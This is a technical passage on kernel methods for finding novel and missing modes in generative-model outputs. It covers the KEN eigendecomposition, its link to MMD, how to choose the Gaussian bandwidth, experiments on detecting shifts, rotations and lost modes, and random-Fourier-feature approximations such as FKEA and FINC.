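Multiplying M by (0, 1, 0, 0) halves the vector, so its eigenvalue is +0.5. Its only non-zero entry marks the sample from E. Multiplying M by (1, 0, −1, −1) gives −0.5 times the same vector, whose non-zero entries mark the three samples from A. We expect these eigenvalues because E makes up half the candidate set and none of the reference set, while A makes up half the candidate set and all of the reference set.

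M is not symmetric, and eigenvalue software is slower for such matrices. Zhang and colleagues get around this with a Cholesky decomposition, which writes J as VᵀV, where V has only zeros below its diagonal. The whole procedure is:

1. Compute the kernel values within and between the two sets, and assemble J.
2. Find the upper-triangular matrix V for which J = VᵀV.
3. Compute the symmetric matrix Γ = VDVᵀ.
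4. Find the positive eigenvalues λᵢ of Γ and their eigenvectors uᵢ, each of length 1.
5. For each uᵢ, compute Vᵀuᵢ. Multiply its first n entries by √n and the rest by √(m/η) to get one score per sample.
6. If the scores of the candidate samples sum to a negative number, change the sign of all the scores for that mode.
7. Compute S and KEN from the eigenvalues, and display the candidate samples with the highest scores for each mode.

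Γ has the right eigenvalues for the same reason as before: if VDVᵀu = λu, multiplying by DVᵀ gives M(DVᵀu) = λ(DVᵀu).

The algorithm printed in the paper omits step 5, but without it the entries of uᵢ do not correspond to samples. For example, suppose there are three candidate samples, two identical and the third unlike them, and no reference set. Γ correctly has the eigenvalues 2/3 and 1/3, but its leading eigenvector is (1, 0, 0), which marks only one of the two identical samples. Multiplying by Vᵀ gives a multiple of (1, 1, 0), which marks both.

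After step 5, each score is the inner product of a sample's feature vector with the eigenvector of Λ. With a Gaussian kernel, the score lies between −1 and 1. Ideally, it is 1 for samples of the mode and 0 for all others. The reference samples also have scores, and the highest-scoring ones are worth displaying. If they include real images of the same kind, the generator is producing a mode already in the reference data too often; otherwise, the mode is probably new. Step 6 is necessary because v and −v are equally good eigenvectors, and the software may return either.

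The scores extend to samples that were not part of the calculation. Write aᵢ for the scores of the candidate samples and bⱼ for those of the reference samples. Taking the inner product of both sides of Λv = λv with φ(t) gives the score of any new sample t:

score(t) = (1/λ) [(1/n) Σ aᵢ k(t, xᵢ) − (η/m) Σ bⱼ k(t, yⱼ)]

Zhang and colleagues describe a scoring function of this kind. It resembles the witness function but weights each sample in proportion to its membership in the mode. An analyst can use it to sort held-out samples into the modes found in the training half.

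Exact duplicates make J singular, which causes standard Cholesky routines to stop with an error. The usual remedy is to add a very small constant to the diagonal. The size of J is a bigger problem. With 5,000 samples in each set, J has 100 million entries and takes 800 megabytes in double precision. Computing time grows with the cube of n + m, so doubling both sets makes it eight times as long. The later Fourier-based method of Zhang and colleagues avoids this growth.

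### How the eigenvalues relate to MMD

The covariance difference contains an MMD. To see this, treat the matrix φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ as one long feature vector. The inner product of two such vectors, entry by entry, is

⟨φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ, φ(y)φ(y)ᵀ⟩ = ⟨φ(x), φ(y)⟩² = k(x, y)²

So C_X is the kernel mean of the candidate set under the kernel k², and the distance between C_X and C_Y is an MMD. The sum of the squared entries of a symmetric matrix equals the sum of its squared eigenvalues. At η = 1, this gives

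Σ λᵢ² = E k(x, x′)² + E k(y, y′)² − 2E k(x, y)² = MMD² under k²

Here the sum covers all the eigenvalues of Λ, including the negative ones. In the five-mode example, it is 0.035, the same MMD² as before, because similarities of 0 and 1 do not change when squared. For a Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y)² = exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ²)

which is a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth σ/√2. A covariance comparison with σ = 10 therefore corresponds to an MMD test with σ ≈ 7.1. When both sides come from samples, the MMD estimate has to include the self-pairs.

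The squared eigenvalues thus divide the MMD² under k² among the modes. In the example, A, C and D each contribute 29%, and B and E 7% each. The identity also limits the size of every eigenvalue before any are computed. No λᵢ² can exceed the whole sum, so an MMD² of 0.0001 under k² means that no eigenvalue is larger than 0.01 in absolute value. The identity is also useful for checking the software, because the sum of squares from the eigendecomposition must match the MMD² computed directly from the kernel values.

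Hoyos-Osorio and Sánchez-Giraldo (2024), in *The Representation Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, use the same identity to relate MMD to another comparison of kernel covariances. Let H(C) = −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ be the entropy of the eigenvalues of a covariance, which is the logarithm of the Vendi score. Their divergence compares the entropy of the pooled data with the average entropy of the two sets:

RJSD = H((C_X + C_Y)/2) − ½[H(C_X) + H(C_Y)]

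In the five-mode example, the pooled frequencies are 0.45, 0.325, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.025, and their entropy is 1.251. The two sets have entropies of 1.280 and 1.094, which average 1.187, so the divergence is 1.251 − 1.187 = 0.064. The divergence reaches its maximum of log 2, or about 0.693, when the two sets have nothing in common.

The divergence is symmetric and has no frequency threshold. With a Gaussian kernel, it is 0 only if the distributions are equal, since it is at least one eighth of the MMD² under k². For the generator that replaces C with more of A, it is 0.079, whereas KEN is 0 in both directions. The divergence is therefore the safer choice for a single overall number, but it does not show which set has the additional modes or which samples belong to them.

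The divergence also has a bias that depends on the bandwidth. If σ is so small that every sample resembles only itself, each set of n samples has an entropy of log n, and the pooled set has an entropy of log(2n). The estimate is then log 2, even if both sets come from the same distribution. KEN fails in the same way, because n candidate samples that resemble nothing else score log n, which is about 8.5 for 5,000 samples.

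Hoyos-Osorio and Sánchez-Giraldo reduce the bias by replacing the logarithm in the entropy with the first few terms of a power series. With one term, the divergence becomes a quarter of the MMD² under k². With more terms, it also depends on other properties of the covariances. They tested this on 512 samples from each of two Cauchy distributions, for which the true Jensen-Shannon divergence is known. When they tuned the bandwidth to maximise the original estimate, it quickly rose to log 2. The ten-term version stayed close to the true value.

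### What the experiments found

Zhang and colleagues first applied KEN to mixtures of Gaussians, where the correct answer is known. If the candidate set consists entirely of k equally common novel modes, every eigenvalue should be 1/k, S should be 1 and KEN should be ln k. If four novel modes together make up two thirds of the set, each eigenvalue should be 1/6 and KEN should be (2/3) ln 4.

| Candidate set | Ideal KEN | Measured KEN |
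|---|---|---|
| Two novel modes | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Four novel modes | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| Four novel modes, with a third of the samples in shared modes | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The measured scores are close to the ideal ones, as the theorem predicts for clusters that are tight and far apart. In the last row, adding two shared modes to the four novel ones lowers KEN because a smaller part of the set is new. The same change would raise an ideal Vendi score, which measures diversity, from 4 to 6.

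The next experiment showed the same effect with photographs. The reference set contained five kinds of land animal from ImageNet. The candidate set mixed these with one to three kinds of aquatic animal, whose total share α ranged from 0 to 1. At α = 0 the candidate set matched the reference distribution, and at α = 1 it contained only aquatic animals, so it was entirely novel but less varied. As α rose, the diversity scores fell and KEN rose. Zhang and colleagues ran the comparison with Inception, DINOv2 and CLIP embeddings.

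In the ideal case, S would equal α, and KEN would be α ln j for j equally common aquatic kinds. With three kinds, KEN would reach 1.10 at α = 1. With one kind, it would be 0 at every α, so any rise must come from variety within that kind, such as different poses or backgrounds. A KEN score therefore depends on how finely the kernel divides each kind as well as on the number of kinds, and scores are comparable only if the embedding and σ are the same.

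The baselines in this experiment included two scores that start from individual samples. The Rarity score measures how uncommon a sample is by its nearest-neighbour distances to the reference data. The feature likelihood divergence (FLD) uses the likelihoods of the training data and of a separate reference set, and treats novelty as a lack of memorised training samples. By that definition, a generator that draws new pictures of the same five land animals produces novel samples, even though it has no novel modes. Neither score groups the unusual samples, so neither can show, for instance, that they are all fish.

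The images with the largest entries in an eigenvector show what the corresponding mode contains. Zhang and colleagues compared AFHQ, a collection of animal faces, with ImageNet's photographs of dogs, and displayed these images for the three leading eigenvectors. The novel modes were animals other than dogs. The paper's official code, posted by buyeah1109 as *KEN*, includes further examples with 5,000 samples per set and a threshold of 5 or 10. The method found novel modes with all three embeddings, but some embeddings grouped the images by object class and others by visual appearance. By default, the code shows the ten modes with the largest eigenvalues, each as a panel of 25 images.

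Zhang and colleagues also compared face generators in pairs, again with 5,000 samples per model. The direction matters in such comparisons, because each model can have modes that the other lacks. The three distributions in the invented example show how to read the results at η = 1:

| Candidate set | Reference set | Novel modes | S | KEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator that omits D | Generator that omits C | B, C, E | 0.20 | 0.208 |
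| Generator that omits C | Generator that omits D | A, D | 0.20 | 0.139 |
| Generator that omits D | Real data | A, B, E | 0.20 | 0.208 |
| Generator that omits C | Real data | A | 0.20 | 0 |

When the reference set is the other generator, C is a novel mode of the generator that omits D, even though that generator produces C only half as often as it should. Finding out which of two models is wrong therefore requires comparing them with real data, because comparing them with each other shows only where they differ. KEN would also give the generator that omits D the higher novelty score, but two of that generator's three novel modes relative to the real data are familiar ones that it produces slightly too often.

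Zhang and colleagues used a threshold of η = 10 to look for modes missing from a latent diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from noise in a compressed representation and removing it step by step. With 5,000 samples per set, a mode with 50 real faces would have an ideal eigenvalue of 0.010 if the model generated no faces from it, 0.006 if it generated two, 0.002 if it generated four, and 0 if it generated five, at which point the mode would no longer count as missing. At η = 1, the corresponding values are 0.0100, 0.0096, 0.0092 and 0.0090, so the higher threshold separates absent modes from rare ones much more clearly. It does not remove chance results, because a single unusual real portrait that resembles nothing in the generated set has an eigenvalue of 0.0002 at any threshold.

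## Choosing the bandwidth

The eigenvalues of a kernel covariance match the mode frequencies only if samples from the same mode have a similarity near 1 and samples from different modes have a similarity near 0. With a Gaussian kernel, these similarities depend on the bandwidth σ. The power of the MMD test also depends on σ, but the value that maximizes it may be a poor choice for finding modes.

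### The two extremes

When σ is much larger than every distance between samples, the Gaussian kernel is almost a straight line in the squared distance:

k(x, y) ≈ 1 − ‖x − y‖²/2σ²

Let V_P and V_Q be the total variances of the two distributions, summed over all coordinates of the embedding, and let Δμ be the difference between their ordinary means. The average squared distance is 2V_P between two draws from P, 2V_Q between two draws from Q, and V_P + V_Q + ‖Δμ‖² between one draw from each. In the formula for MMD², the ones and the variances cancel, which leaves

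MMD² ≈ ‖Δμ‖²/σ²

Radzikowski and Modrzejewski derive this limit and show that differences in covariance enter only in the next term, which shrinks as 1/σ⁴. A very wide Gaussian kernel therefore compares means and almost nothing else. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the real samples lie at −1 and +1, and the generator puts half its samples at 0 and a quarter at each of −√2 and +√2. MMD² is 0.39 with σ = 0.5 but only about 0.000000002 with σ = 10. Because the Gaussian kernel is characteristic, MMD² is never exactly zero here, but at σ = 10 no realistic number of samples would be enough to detect the difference.

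CMMD, the score based on CLIP, fixes σ at 10, so the scale of the embeddings matters. If an evaluator scales the CLIP vectors to length 1, as is common, they are at most 2 apart and every kernel value is at least 0.98. The score is then close to a rescaled difference of means.

KEN tends to 0 as σ grows because all the feature vectors approach the same vector e. Both covariances then approach eeᵀ, so C_X − ηC_Y approaches (1 − η)eeᵀ, which has no positive eigenvalue for η ≥ 1.

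At the other extreme, when σ is very small, every sample resembles only itself and KEN is log n. It therefore rises from 8.5 for 5,000 samples to 10.8 for 50,000, and a perfect generator scores the same as one that produces noise. The unbiased estimate of MMD² tends to 0, because the similarity between any two different samples does too. Between the extremes, KEN depends on both σ and n, so two KEN scores are comparable only if they use the same σ and n.

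### The range where eigenvalues match frequencies

The theorem behind KEN shows how much room there is between the extremes. For a single set, it limits the squared errors of the eigenvalues by a sum of two kinds of term. Let s² be the variance of a mode in each coordinate, d the number of coordinates and D the distance between the centres of two modes. Apart from constants and frequencies, the terms are

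1 − (1 + 2s²/σ²)^(−d/2)  and  exp(−D²/σ²)

The first measures spread. For a Gaussian mode, (1 + 2s²/σ²)^(−d/2) is the average similarity between two of its samples, so the term is the amount by which that average falls short of 1. When s² is small compared with σ², the average similarity is close to exp(−V/σ²), where V = ds² is the total variance within the mode. The second term measures overlap between modes. Both are small only if

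V ≪ σ² ≪ D²

The total variance grows with the dimension, which makes the left-hand condition hard to meet. Suppose each coordinate has a variance of 0.001σ², so it typically deviates from the centre of the mode by only 3% of the bandwidth. The spread term is 0.002 in two dimensions, but 0.87 in the 2,048 dimensions of an Inception embedding. Two samples of the same mode are about 2σ apart there, and their similarity is only 0.13. If the mode contains 500 of 5,000 samples, its eigenvalue is about 0.013 instead of 0.10. The two-set version of the theorem has 4s² in place of 2s², which raises the spread term to 0.98.

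Suppose an analyst wants an average similarity of at least 0.9 within a mode and a similarity of at most 0.1 between the centres of two modes. If V is the total variance within a mode and D is the distance between the centres, the first requirement gives σ² ≥ 9.5V and the second gives σ² ≤ D²/4.6. No σ meets both unless D is at least 6.6√V, and many modes in real embeddings are probably closer together than that.

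The method can still be useful outside this range. If every mode has the same spread, a narrow σ shrinks all the eigenvalues by about the same factor, so their order doesn't change. If the spreads differ, the diffuse modes fall in the ranking. For example, two novel modes with the same excess frequency of 0.05 would have eigenvalues of about 0.045 and 0.007 if V/σ² were 0.1 for one and 2 for the other. An analyst who looked only at the top few eigenvalues could easily miss the second mode.

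Small shifts of a shared mode set another lower limit on σ. Suppose both sets contain a tight mode with frequency p, but its centre in the generated set is a distance δ from its centre in the real set, like the spaniels with slightly smooth fur. Let c = exp(−δ²/2σ²) be the similarity between the two centres. At η = 1, the mode no longer cancels but leaves two eigenvalues:

±p√(1 − c²)

With p = 0.20 and δ = 0.1σ, these eigenvalues are ±0.02. With δ = 0.5σ, they are ±0.094, almost as large as those of modes C and D, which the generator in the five-mode example really lacks. A narrow bandwidth thus makes a slight difference in style look like both a novel mode and a missing mode.

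An analyst can estimate V and D from a few labelled groups, such as breeds of dog. V is half the average squared distance between two members of the same group, and D is the distance between the groups' averages.

### Rules for choosing σ

The median heuristic sets σ to the median distance between samples. It needs no tuning, and KAD uses it. It is a reasonable default for an overall test, but the bandwidth it gives is too wide for separating modes. In a dataset with many modes, most pairs of samples come from different modes, so the median is a distance between modes. Two modes that far apart have a similarity of exp(−1/2) = 0.61. Suppose all five modes of the running example are tight and have this similarity to one another. With the generator as the candidate set and η = 1, the positive eigenvalues are then 0.095, 0.027 and 0.020 instead of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. The leading eigenvector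 should score samples of A as 1 and all others as 0, but it gives 0.89 to A, 0.65 to B and E, and 0.37 to C and D.

Research on kernel entropies mostly follows a different rule, which Jalali and colleagues introduced for the Rényi kernel entropy. They chose the smallest σ for which the standard deviation of the reported score, over validation samples, stayed below 0.01. The KEN paper and the later large-scale work of Zhang and colleagues describe 0.01 as a limit on the variance instead. A variance of 0.01 is a standard deviation of 0.1, so someone who reimplements the rule from these later descriptions may accept ten times as much noise. The strictness of the limit also depends on whether the score is the entropy or its exponential, the effective number of modes. The limit makes more sense for the entropy, because Jalali and colleagues report about 1,824 modes for the real ImageNet images,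 and a standard deviation of 0.01 in the entropy corresponds to about 18 of them.

Under each of these readings, the rule measures how well a score repeats from one set of samples to another, not whether the kernel separates the modes. Taken literally, it also accepts a useless bandwidth. If σ is so small that each sample resembles only itself, every set of n distinct samples has an entropy of log n, and the standard deviation is 0. The search therefore has to start with wide bandwidths and stop before the score first becomes too noisy. In the KEN experiments, the rule gave σ between 10 and 15 for Inception features with 5,000 samples per set. More samples reduce the noise, so the rule may allow a smaller σ for a larger set, which would make its scores not comparable with those from a smaller set.

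These values do not transfer to other embeddings. Ospanov and colleagues tuned σ separately for each dataset, choosing 7 for the pixels of handwritten digits, 25 for ImageNet photographs in DINOv2 and 0.9 for a text embedding from OpenAI. The text vectors have length 1, so two texts whose vectors are at right angles still have a similarity of 0.29 at σ = 0.9. The text experiment used 500,000 paragraphs that GPT-3.5 wrote about 100 countries. The hundred paragraphs that scored highest on the leading eigenvector covered five African countries: Burkina Faso, Benin, Chad, Burundi and Cameroon. The third eigenvector picked out only Azerbaijan. A narrower kernel might have split the first group, but whether "African countries" or "Benin" is the right mode depends on the purpose of the comparison.

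An informal alternative, borrowed from spectral clustering, is to look for a gap in the sorted eigenvalues. Four tight modes produce four large eigenvalues and then a sharp drop. The size of the gap alone is not enough to choose σ, because for a single set the gap is largest when σ is so wide that all samples merge into one mode with an eigenvalue of 1. It is more informative to repeat the decomposition over a range of bandwidths and look for a stretch where the number of eigenvalues above the gap stays the same. Rare modes may still fall below the gap. In a set of 5,000 samples, a mode with a frequency of 0.1% has an eigenvalue of at most 0.001, while isolated samples each have an eigenvalue of 0.0002.

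σ can be chosen to maximise the power of the MMD test, as with the optimised kernels described earlier, but this requires setting aside part of the data. The chosen σ suits whichever difference is easiest to detect. If the generator's images are all slightly too bright and it also omits a rare mode, this method will probably select a wide kernel that detects the brightness difference but not the missing mode.

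Aggregated tests avoid choosing a single bandwidth by using several kernels. MMDAgg, published by Schrab and colleagues in 2023, runs a test for each kernel, with stricter thresholds that keep the overall false alarm rate at the chosen level, and detects a difference if any of the tests does. MMD-FUSE, published the same year, combines the kernels' statistics into a soft maximum and compares it with the values from shuffled labels. Neither method needs to split the data. Both are good for deciding whether two sets differ, but an eigendecomposition still needs one kernel with one σ.

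### Shifts, contractions and rotations in real embeddings

In October 2026, Radzikowski and Modrzejewski published measurements of what KID's cubic kernel and KAD's median-bandwidth kernel can detect. They used five sets of embeddings: folk tunes in notation embedded with CLaMP 2, audio clips embedded with VGGish and with PANNs, and CIFAR-10 and STL-10 images embedded with Inception. For each test, they drew two separate samples from the same collection, altered one in a known way, and ran a permutation test with 500 shuffles at the 5% level. They repeated each test with 20 fresh draws, extending this to 50 draws where the result was in the middle range and supported a claim.

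The main alterations were:

- a mean shift, which moves every sample by the same vector
- a contraction, which pulls every sample towards the mean
- a rotation about the mean, which keeps the mean and the total variance but changes which directions vary most

The researchers matched the alterations by transport distance to make them comparable. Transport distance is the root-mean-square distance that samples must move to turn one distribution into the other. By this measure, the rotation was at least as large as the shift. Most tests used 780 samples per set, the size of the smallest genre in their music data. The table shows how often each kernel detected the weak version of each alteration, in which the shift is a tenth of the typical distance from the mean.

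| Alteration | Embeddings | Gaussian, σ² = median² | Cubic (KID) | Gaussian, σ² = 0.05 × median² | MMDAgg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | Music and audio | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Mean shift | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Contraction | Music and audio | 100% | 0–15% | – | – |
| Contraction | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 20% | 100% | – |
| Rotation | Music and audio | 5–20% | 0–10% | 100% | 90–100% |
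| Rotation | CIFAR-10 | 15% | 15% | 52% | 100% |

Both defaults always detected the shift but rarely detected the rotation. Chen's *What FID hides* (August 2026), which Radzikowski and Modrzejewski discuss as concurrent work, also ran KID as a permutation test on CIFAR-10 and found it weak against changes in spread. To address this, Chen proposes a diagnostic that combines six tests.

For music and audio, the useful range for σ² was 0.05 to 0.1 times the median squared distance, which puts σ at 22% to 32% of the median distance. In that range, the Gaussian kernel detected the rotation in 18 to 20 of 20 runs, compared with at most 5 of 20 when σ² was half the median squared distance. When σ² was only 0.01 times the median squared distance, the kernel detected even the mean shift in at most 4 of 20 runs, because almost no pairs of samples were close enough to count as similar.

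### Why the kernels differ

The next term in the wide-bandwidth expansion explains much of this pattern. For two Gaussian distributions with equal means and covariances Σ_P and Σ_Q, Radzikowski and Modrzejewski show that

MMD² ≈ [(V_P − V_Q)² + 2‖Σ_P − Σ_Q‖²] / 4σ⁴

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. A contraction changes the total variance and so contributes to both parts. A rotation leaves the total variance alone and contributes only to the second, which is usually much smaller in high dimension.

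A hypothetical embedding with 100 Gaussian coordinates shows how much this matters. Half the coordinates have a variance of 1.5 and half have a variance of 0.5, so V is 100 and the median squared distance is about 200. Three changes each have a transport distance of 1: a shift of length 1 spread evenly over the coordinates, a contraction by 10%, and a rotation by 0.2 radians that turns each high-variance coordinate towards a low-variance one. The contraction lowers V by 19, so the bracket in the formula is 361 + 9 = 370, compared with 0 + 8 = 8 for the rotation.

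With 780 samples per set, the exact values of MMD², divided by the standard deviation of the estimate for two unaltered sets, are:

| Change | σ² = 200 (median) | σ² = 10 (0.05 × median) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | 25 | 13 |
| Contraction | 12 | 230 |
| Rotation | 0.2 | 2.2 |

At the median bandwidth, the rotation can't be distinguished from noise. The narrow kernel makes the rotation about nine times clearer and weakens the signal from the shift, but that signal is strong to begin with.

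The cubic kernel also misses contractions because it has no term for the total variance. Its expansion, given earlier with KID, gives differences in second moments much less weight than differences in means. In the invented embedding, the shift contributes 0.03 to KID through the means, the contraction 0.0014 and the rotation 0.0012. The cubic kernel registers differences in covariance, as Radzikowski and Modrzejewski stress, but in a sample of this size they are too small to distinguish from noise. KID also depends on the scale of the features. In VGGish, the inner products are so large that the kernel is effectively a plain cube, and its KID values are not comparable with those from other embeddings.

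Radzikowski and Modrzejewski cite earlier theory by Ramdas and colleagues (2015), who showed that, under common choices of bandwidth, Gaussian-kernel tests lose power as the dimension grows. They also cite Zhu and Shao (2021), who proved that with small or moderate samples such tests respond mainly to the means and variances of the individual coordinates. A squared distance in high dimension is a sum of many small terms, so it is nearly the same for every pair of samples. The kernel is then almost linear in the squared distance, as it is in the limit of a wide bandwidth, and the test loses most information beyond those means and variances.

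Zhu and Shao also found a way around this, which is to use the ℓ1 distance ‖x − y‖₁, the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates instead of their squares. The average of |xᵢ − yᵢ| depends on the whole distribution of a coordinate, whereas the average of (xᵢ − yᵢ)² depends only on its mean and variance. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski tried the kernel exp(−‖x − y‖₁/s) on CIFAR-10, with s set to the median distance. It detected the rotation in 20 of 20 runs, compared with 5 for the same kernel with Euclidean distance. The advantage vanished when they kept only the main directions of variation in the Inception features. With 64 of these directions, the ℓ1 kernel detected the rotation in 2 of 20 runs. MMDAgg did well on images because its default collection includes ℓ1 kernels. With Gaussian kernels alone, it detected the rotation in 5 of 20 runs.

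Dimension only partly explains whether the median bandwidth works. In a sixth embedding, with variance concentrated in about 11 effective directions, the median bandwidth detected the rotation every time. But after the researchers reduced the Inception features to about 13 effective directions, it detected the rotation in only 4 of 20 runs. They conclude that finding the right kernel requires measurement on the embedding being used.

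### Larger samples and real models

On CIFAR-10, the median bandwidth detects the rotation reliably only with more samples. It detected the rotation in 3 of 20 runs with 2,500 samples per set, in 17 of 20 with 5,000, and in every run with 10,000 or 20,000. The narrow Gaussian kernel needed only 2,500 samples to detect it every time, and MMDAgg needed only 780. The cubic kernel detected it in 2 of 10 runs with 10,000 samples and 2 of 5 with 20,000, which is too few runs to show whether its power was rising. MMDAgg is slower, however, taking about 24 minutes per test on a single processor with 10,000 samples per set, compared with 90 seconds for the median bandwidth.

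The choice of kernel rarely affects whether a test can distinguish a generator's output from real data. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski ran ten comparisons of models and datasets, some in two embeddings. With 780 samples per set, every kernel detected the difference, except that the narrow Gaussian kernel missed one pair. Real generators differ from their data far more than the artificial rotations do. In one set of measurements, the rotation changed KID and KAD by less than one standard deviation of their values between random halves of the reference data, while replacing real samples with a model's output changed them by 48 to 744 standard deviations.

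However, the bandwidth can change which of two models looks better. The researchers compared two audio generators, MusicGen and Stable Audio, with real clips in the VGGish embedding. At the median bandwidth, Stable Audio was closer to the real clips in 19 of 20 subsamples. At 0.05 times the median squared distance, MusicGen was closer in all 20. The data do not show which ranking is right. The researchers recommend publishing every kernel distance with its sample size and a list of the changes it can detect at that size.

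### Lost modes

The experiments on missing modes are the most relevant to finding differences between generators, and their results are the least encouraging. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski divided each collection into ten clusters, then removed half of the largest cluster from one sample and replaced it with other samples. Both default kernels detected the loss, but mostly because it shifted the overall mean. When the researchers moved the mean back, the default kernels failed to detect the remaining difference.

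The narrow Gaussian kernel and MMDAgg still seemed to detect the missing mode in every run when the researchers at first replaced the deleted samples by drawing again from the remaining ones. But this made 8% to 10% of the sample duplicates, and both methods also reported a difference in every run when the researchers added the same share of duplicates without deleting any mode. A narrow kernel responds strongly to duplicates because a copy has a similarity of 1 to its original, while most other pairs have a similarity near 0.

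Filling the gap with fresh samples removed this confound. The table shows how often each kernel detected the loss with the mean restored.

| Embedding | Gaussian, median | Cubic | Gaussian, 0.05 | MMDAgg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLaMP 2 | 8% | 4% | 68% | 48% |
| VGGish | 5% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| PANNs | 8% | 6% | 30% | 100% |

No kernel was reliable in all three embeddings. MMDAgg detected the loss every time in PANNs and never in VGGish, even though both embeddings came from the same audio clips.

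Restoring the mean is artificial, so the researchers also tested a loss that barely moves the mean on its own, by deleting half of whichever cluster shifted the mean least. In all five embeddings, each of the four kernel methods detected this loss in at most 7 of 50 runs. The Fréchet distance, run as a permutation test, detected it in 1 to 4 of 20 runs. Precision, recall, density and coverage, four scores based on nearest neighbours, did no better.

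A different kind of loss, reduced variety within each mode, was easy to detect. When the researchers pulled every sample towards the centre of its own cluster, leaving the mean unchanged, the median and narrow Gaussian kernels and MMDAgg detected the change in at least 19 of 20 runs. The cubic kernel detected it in at most 2 of 20 runs at the weaker setting. Detecting this kind of collapse therefore does not show that a kernel will detect missing modes.

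If ten modes were equally common, tight and separate, deleting half of one would give an MMD² of 0.0028. With 780 samples per set, that is 2.6 times the standard deviation expected from chance, so a test would detect it in most runs. Detection rates were much lower for the least noticeable loss, which suggests that real clusters are far from this ideal at the bandwidths tested, although the deleted cluster may also have been smaller than average. Counting cluster members would again work better than MMD. A cluster with a tenth of the samples would have about 78 members in one set and 39 in the other, which gives a p-value of about 0.004 after correcting for ten clusters. However, this experiment favours counting because the clusters line up with the loss by construction.

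## Large samples and prompted models

Comparing rare modes takes tens of thousands of samples per set, and at that size the exact KEN calculation becomes very slow and runs out of memory. The usual remedy is to replace the Gaussian kernel's infinitely long feature vectors with a few thousand random features. The same features make it practical to compare two models prompt by prompt, which is impossible using their outputs alone.

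### Why the exact calculation takes cubic time

With n candidate and m reference samples, the KEN matrix has N = n + m rows. Eigenvalue software usually starts by reducing the matrix to one with non-zero entries only on or next to the diagonal. It does this one column at a time, and each of the roughly N steps changes nearly all the remaining entries, which takes up to N² operations. The total time therefore grows as N³. A Cholesky decomposition is faster by a constant factor but is also cubic. Going from 5,000 samples per set to 50,000 multiplies the time by about 1,000, and the matrix grows to 10 billion entries, or 80 gigabytes in double precision.

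A much faster exact method for the related diversity scores is unlikely. Ospanov and colleagues prove that computing a Vendi score is at least as hard as multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes about n^2.37 operations with the best known algorithms. The Rényi kernel entropy is an exception because it depends on the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which equals the average squared kernel value. Computing that average still takes n² operations.

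### Random Fourier features

In 2007, Rahimi and Recht, in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, proposed approximating the kernel itself instead of the kernel matrix. They draw a random vector ω, called a frequency, from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/σ² in each coordinate. For two samples x and y, the number ωᵀ(x − y) is then Gaussian with variance ‖x − y‖²/σ². The average cosine of a Gaussian number with mean 0 and variance v is exp(−v/2), so

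E cos(ωᵀ(x − y)) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²) = k(x, y)

The Gaussian kernel is an average of cosines. If x and y are close together, nearly every frequency gives a cosine near 1. If they are far apart, the cosines are scattered between −1 and 1 and average to about 0.

Since cos(a − b) = cos a cos b + sin a sin b, each cosine is an inner product of two short vectors, one for x and one for y. With r frequencies, the feature vector of a sample is

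φ̃(x) = (1/√r) [cos(ω₁ᵀx), sin(ω₁ᵀx), …, cos(ωᵣᵀx), sin(ωᵣᵀx)]

The feature vector φ̃(x) has 2r coordinates, and the inner product φ̃(x)ᵀφ̃(y) is the average of the r cosines. The method works for any continuous kernel that depends only on x − y and equals 1 when x = y, as long as the frequencies come from the distribution that matches the kernel.

Three frequencies are far too few. For two samples at a distance of σ, the true similarity is 0.61, but if the three angles ωᵀ(x − y) happen to be 0.3, −1.2 and 2.0, the estimate is 0.30. Sutherland and Schneider (2015), in *On the Error of Random Fourier Features*, worked out the variance exactly. For a Gaussian kernel, it gives a standard deviation of

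(1 − k(x, y)²) / √(2r)

With r = 2,000, this is 0.010 for the two samples above and 0.016 for two samples that are far apart. It is 0 for a sample compared with itself, so the approximate kernel is still normalized and the eigenvalues of each covariance sum to 1.

A common variant replaces the cosine and sine pairs with features of the form √2·cos(ωᵀx + b), where b is a random offset. Sutherland and Schneider show that for the Gaussian kernel, this variant always has higher variance for the same number of features. It also gets the similarity of a sample to itself slightly wrong. Three machine learning libraries, including scikit-learn, used this variant in 2015, so it is worth checking which version a ready-made function computes.

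Rahimi and Recht used Fourier features to train classifiers faster. On a forest-cover dataset with 522,000 examples, training with 5,000 frequencies took 71 minutes instead of 44 hours, but the classifier made errors on 11.6% of test examples, compared with 2.2% for the exact method. They found that Fourier features suit problems with smooth structure better than those where a classifier has to memorise local detail, which suggests that they may miss small modes.

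Ospanov and colleagues use the features to compute diversity scores. Their method, Fourier-based Kernel Entropy Approximation (FKEA), averages φ̃(x)φ̃(x)ᵀ over the samples and puts the eigenvalues of the resulting 2r × 2r matrix into the formulas for the Vendi score and the Rényi kernel entropy. With 4,000 frequencies and 10,000 ImageNet photographs, FKEA computed a Vendi score in 11 seconds, while the exact method took 286 seconds. The exact method ran out of memory at 40,000 photographs, but FKEA processed 250,000 in 267 seconds.

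### FINC: the covariance difference in random features

Zhang and colleagues presented the version for two sample sets at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025. They call it Fourier-based Identification of Novel Clusters (FINC). It works as follows:

1. Choose σ, the frequency threshold η and the number of frequencies r. Draw ω₁, …, ωᵣ once and use them for both sets.
2. Compute φ̃ for every sample.
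3. Add φ̃(x)φ̃(x)ᵀ/n to a matrix C̃_X for each candidate sample x, and φ̃(y)φ̃(y)ᵀ/m to a matrix C̃_Y for each reference sample y.
4. Compute Λ̃ = C̃_X − ηC̃_Y.
5. Find the positive eigenvalues of Λ̃ and their eigenvectors u.
6. Score each sample t by the inner product of u with φ̃(t), and display the candidate samples with the highest scores for each mode.

The sign of each eigenvector is still arbitrary, so it needs the same correction as in KEN. But Λ̃ is already symmetric, so this method doesn't need a Cholesky decomposition. Step 3 processes one sample at a time and can then discard it, so the memory required does not depend on the number of samples. With r = 2,000, each covariance has 4,000 rows and takes 128 megabytes. Step 3 takes time proportional to (n + m)(2r)², and step 5 takes time proportional to (2r)³.

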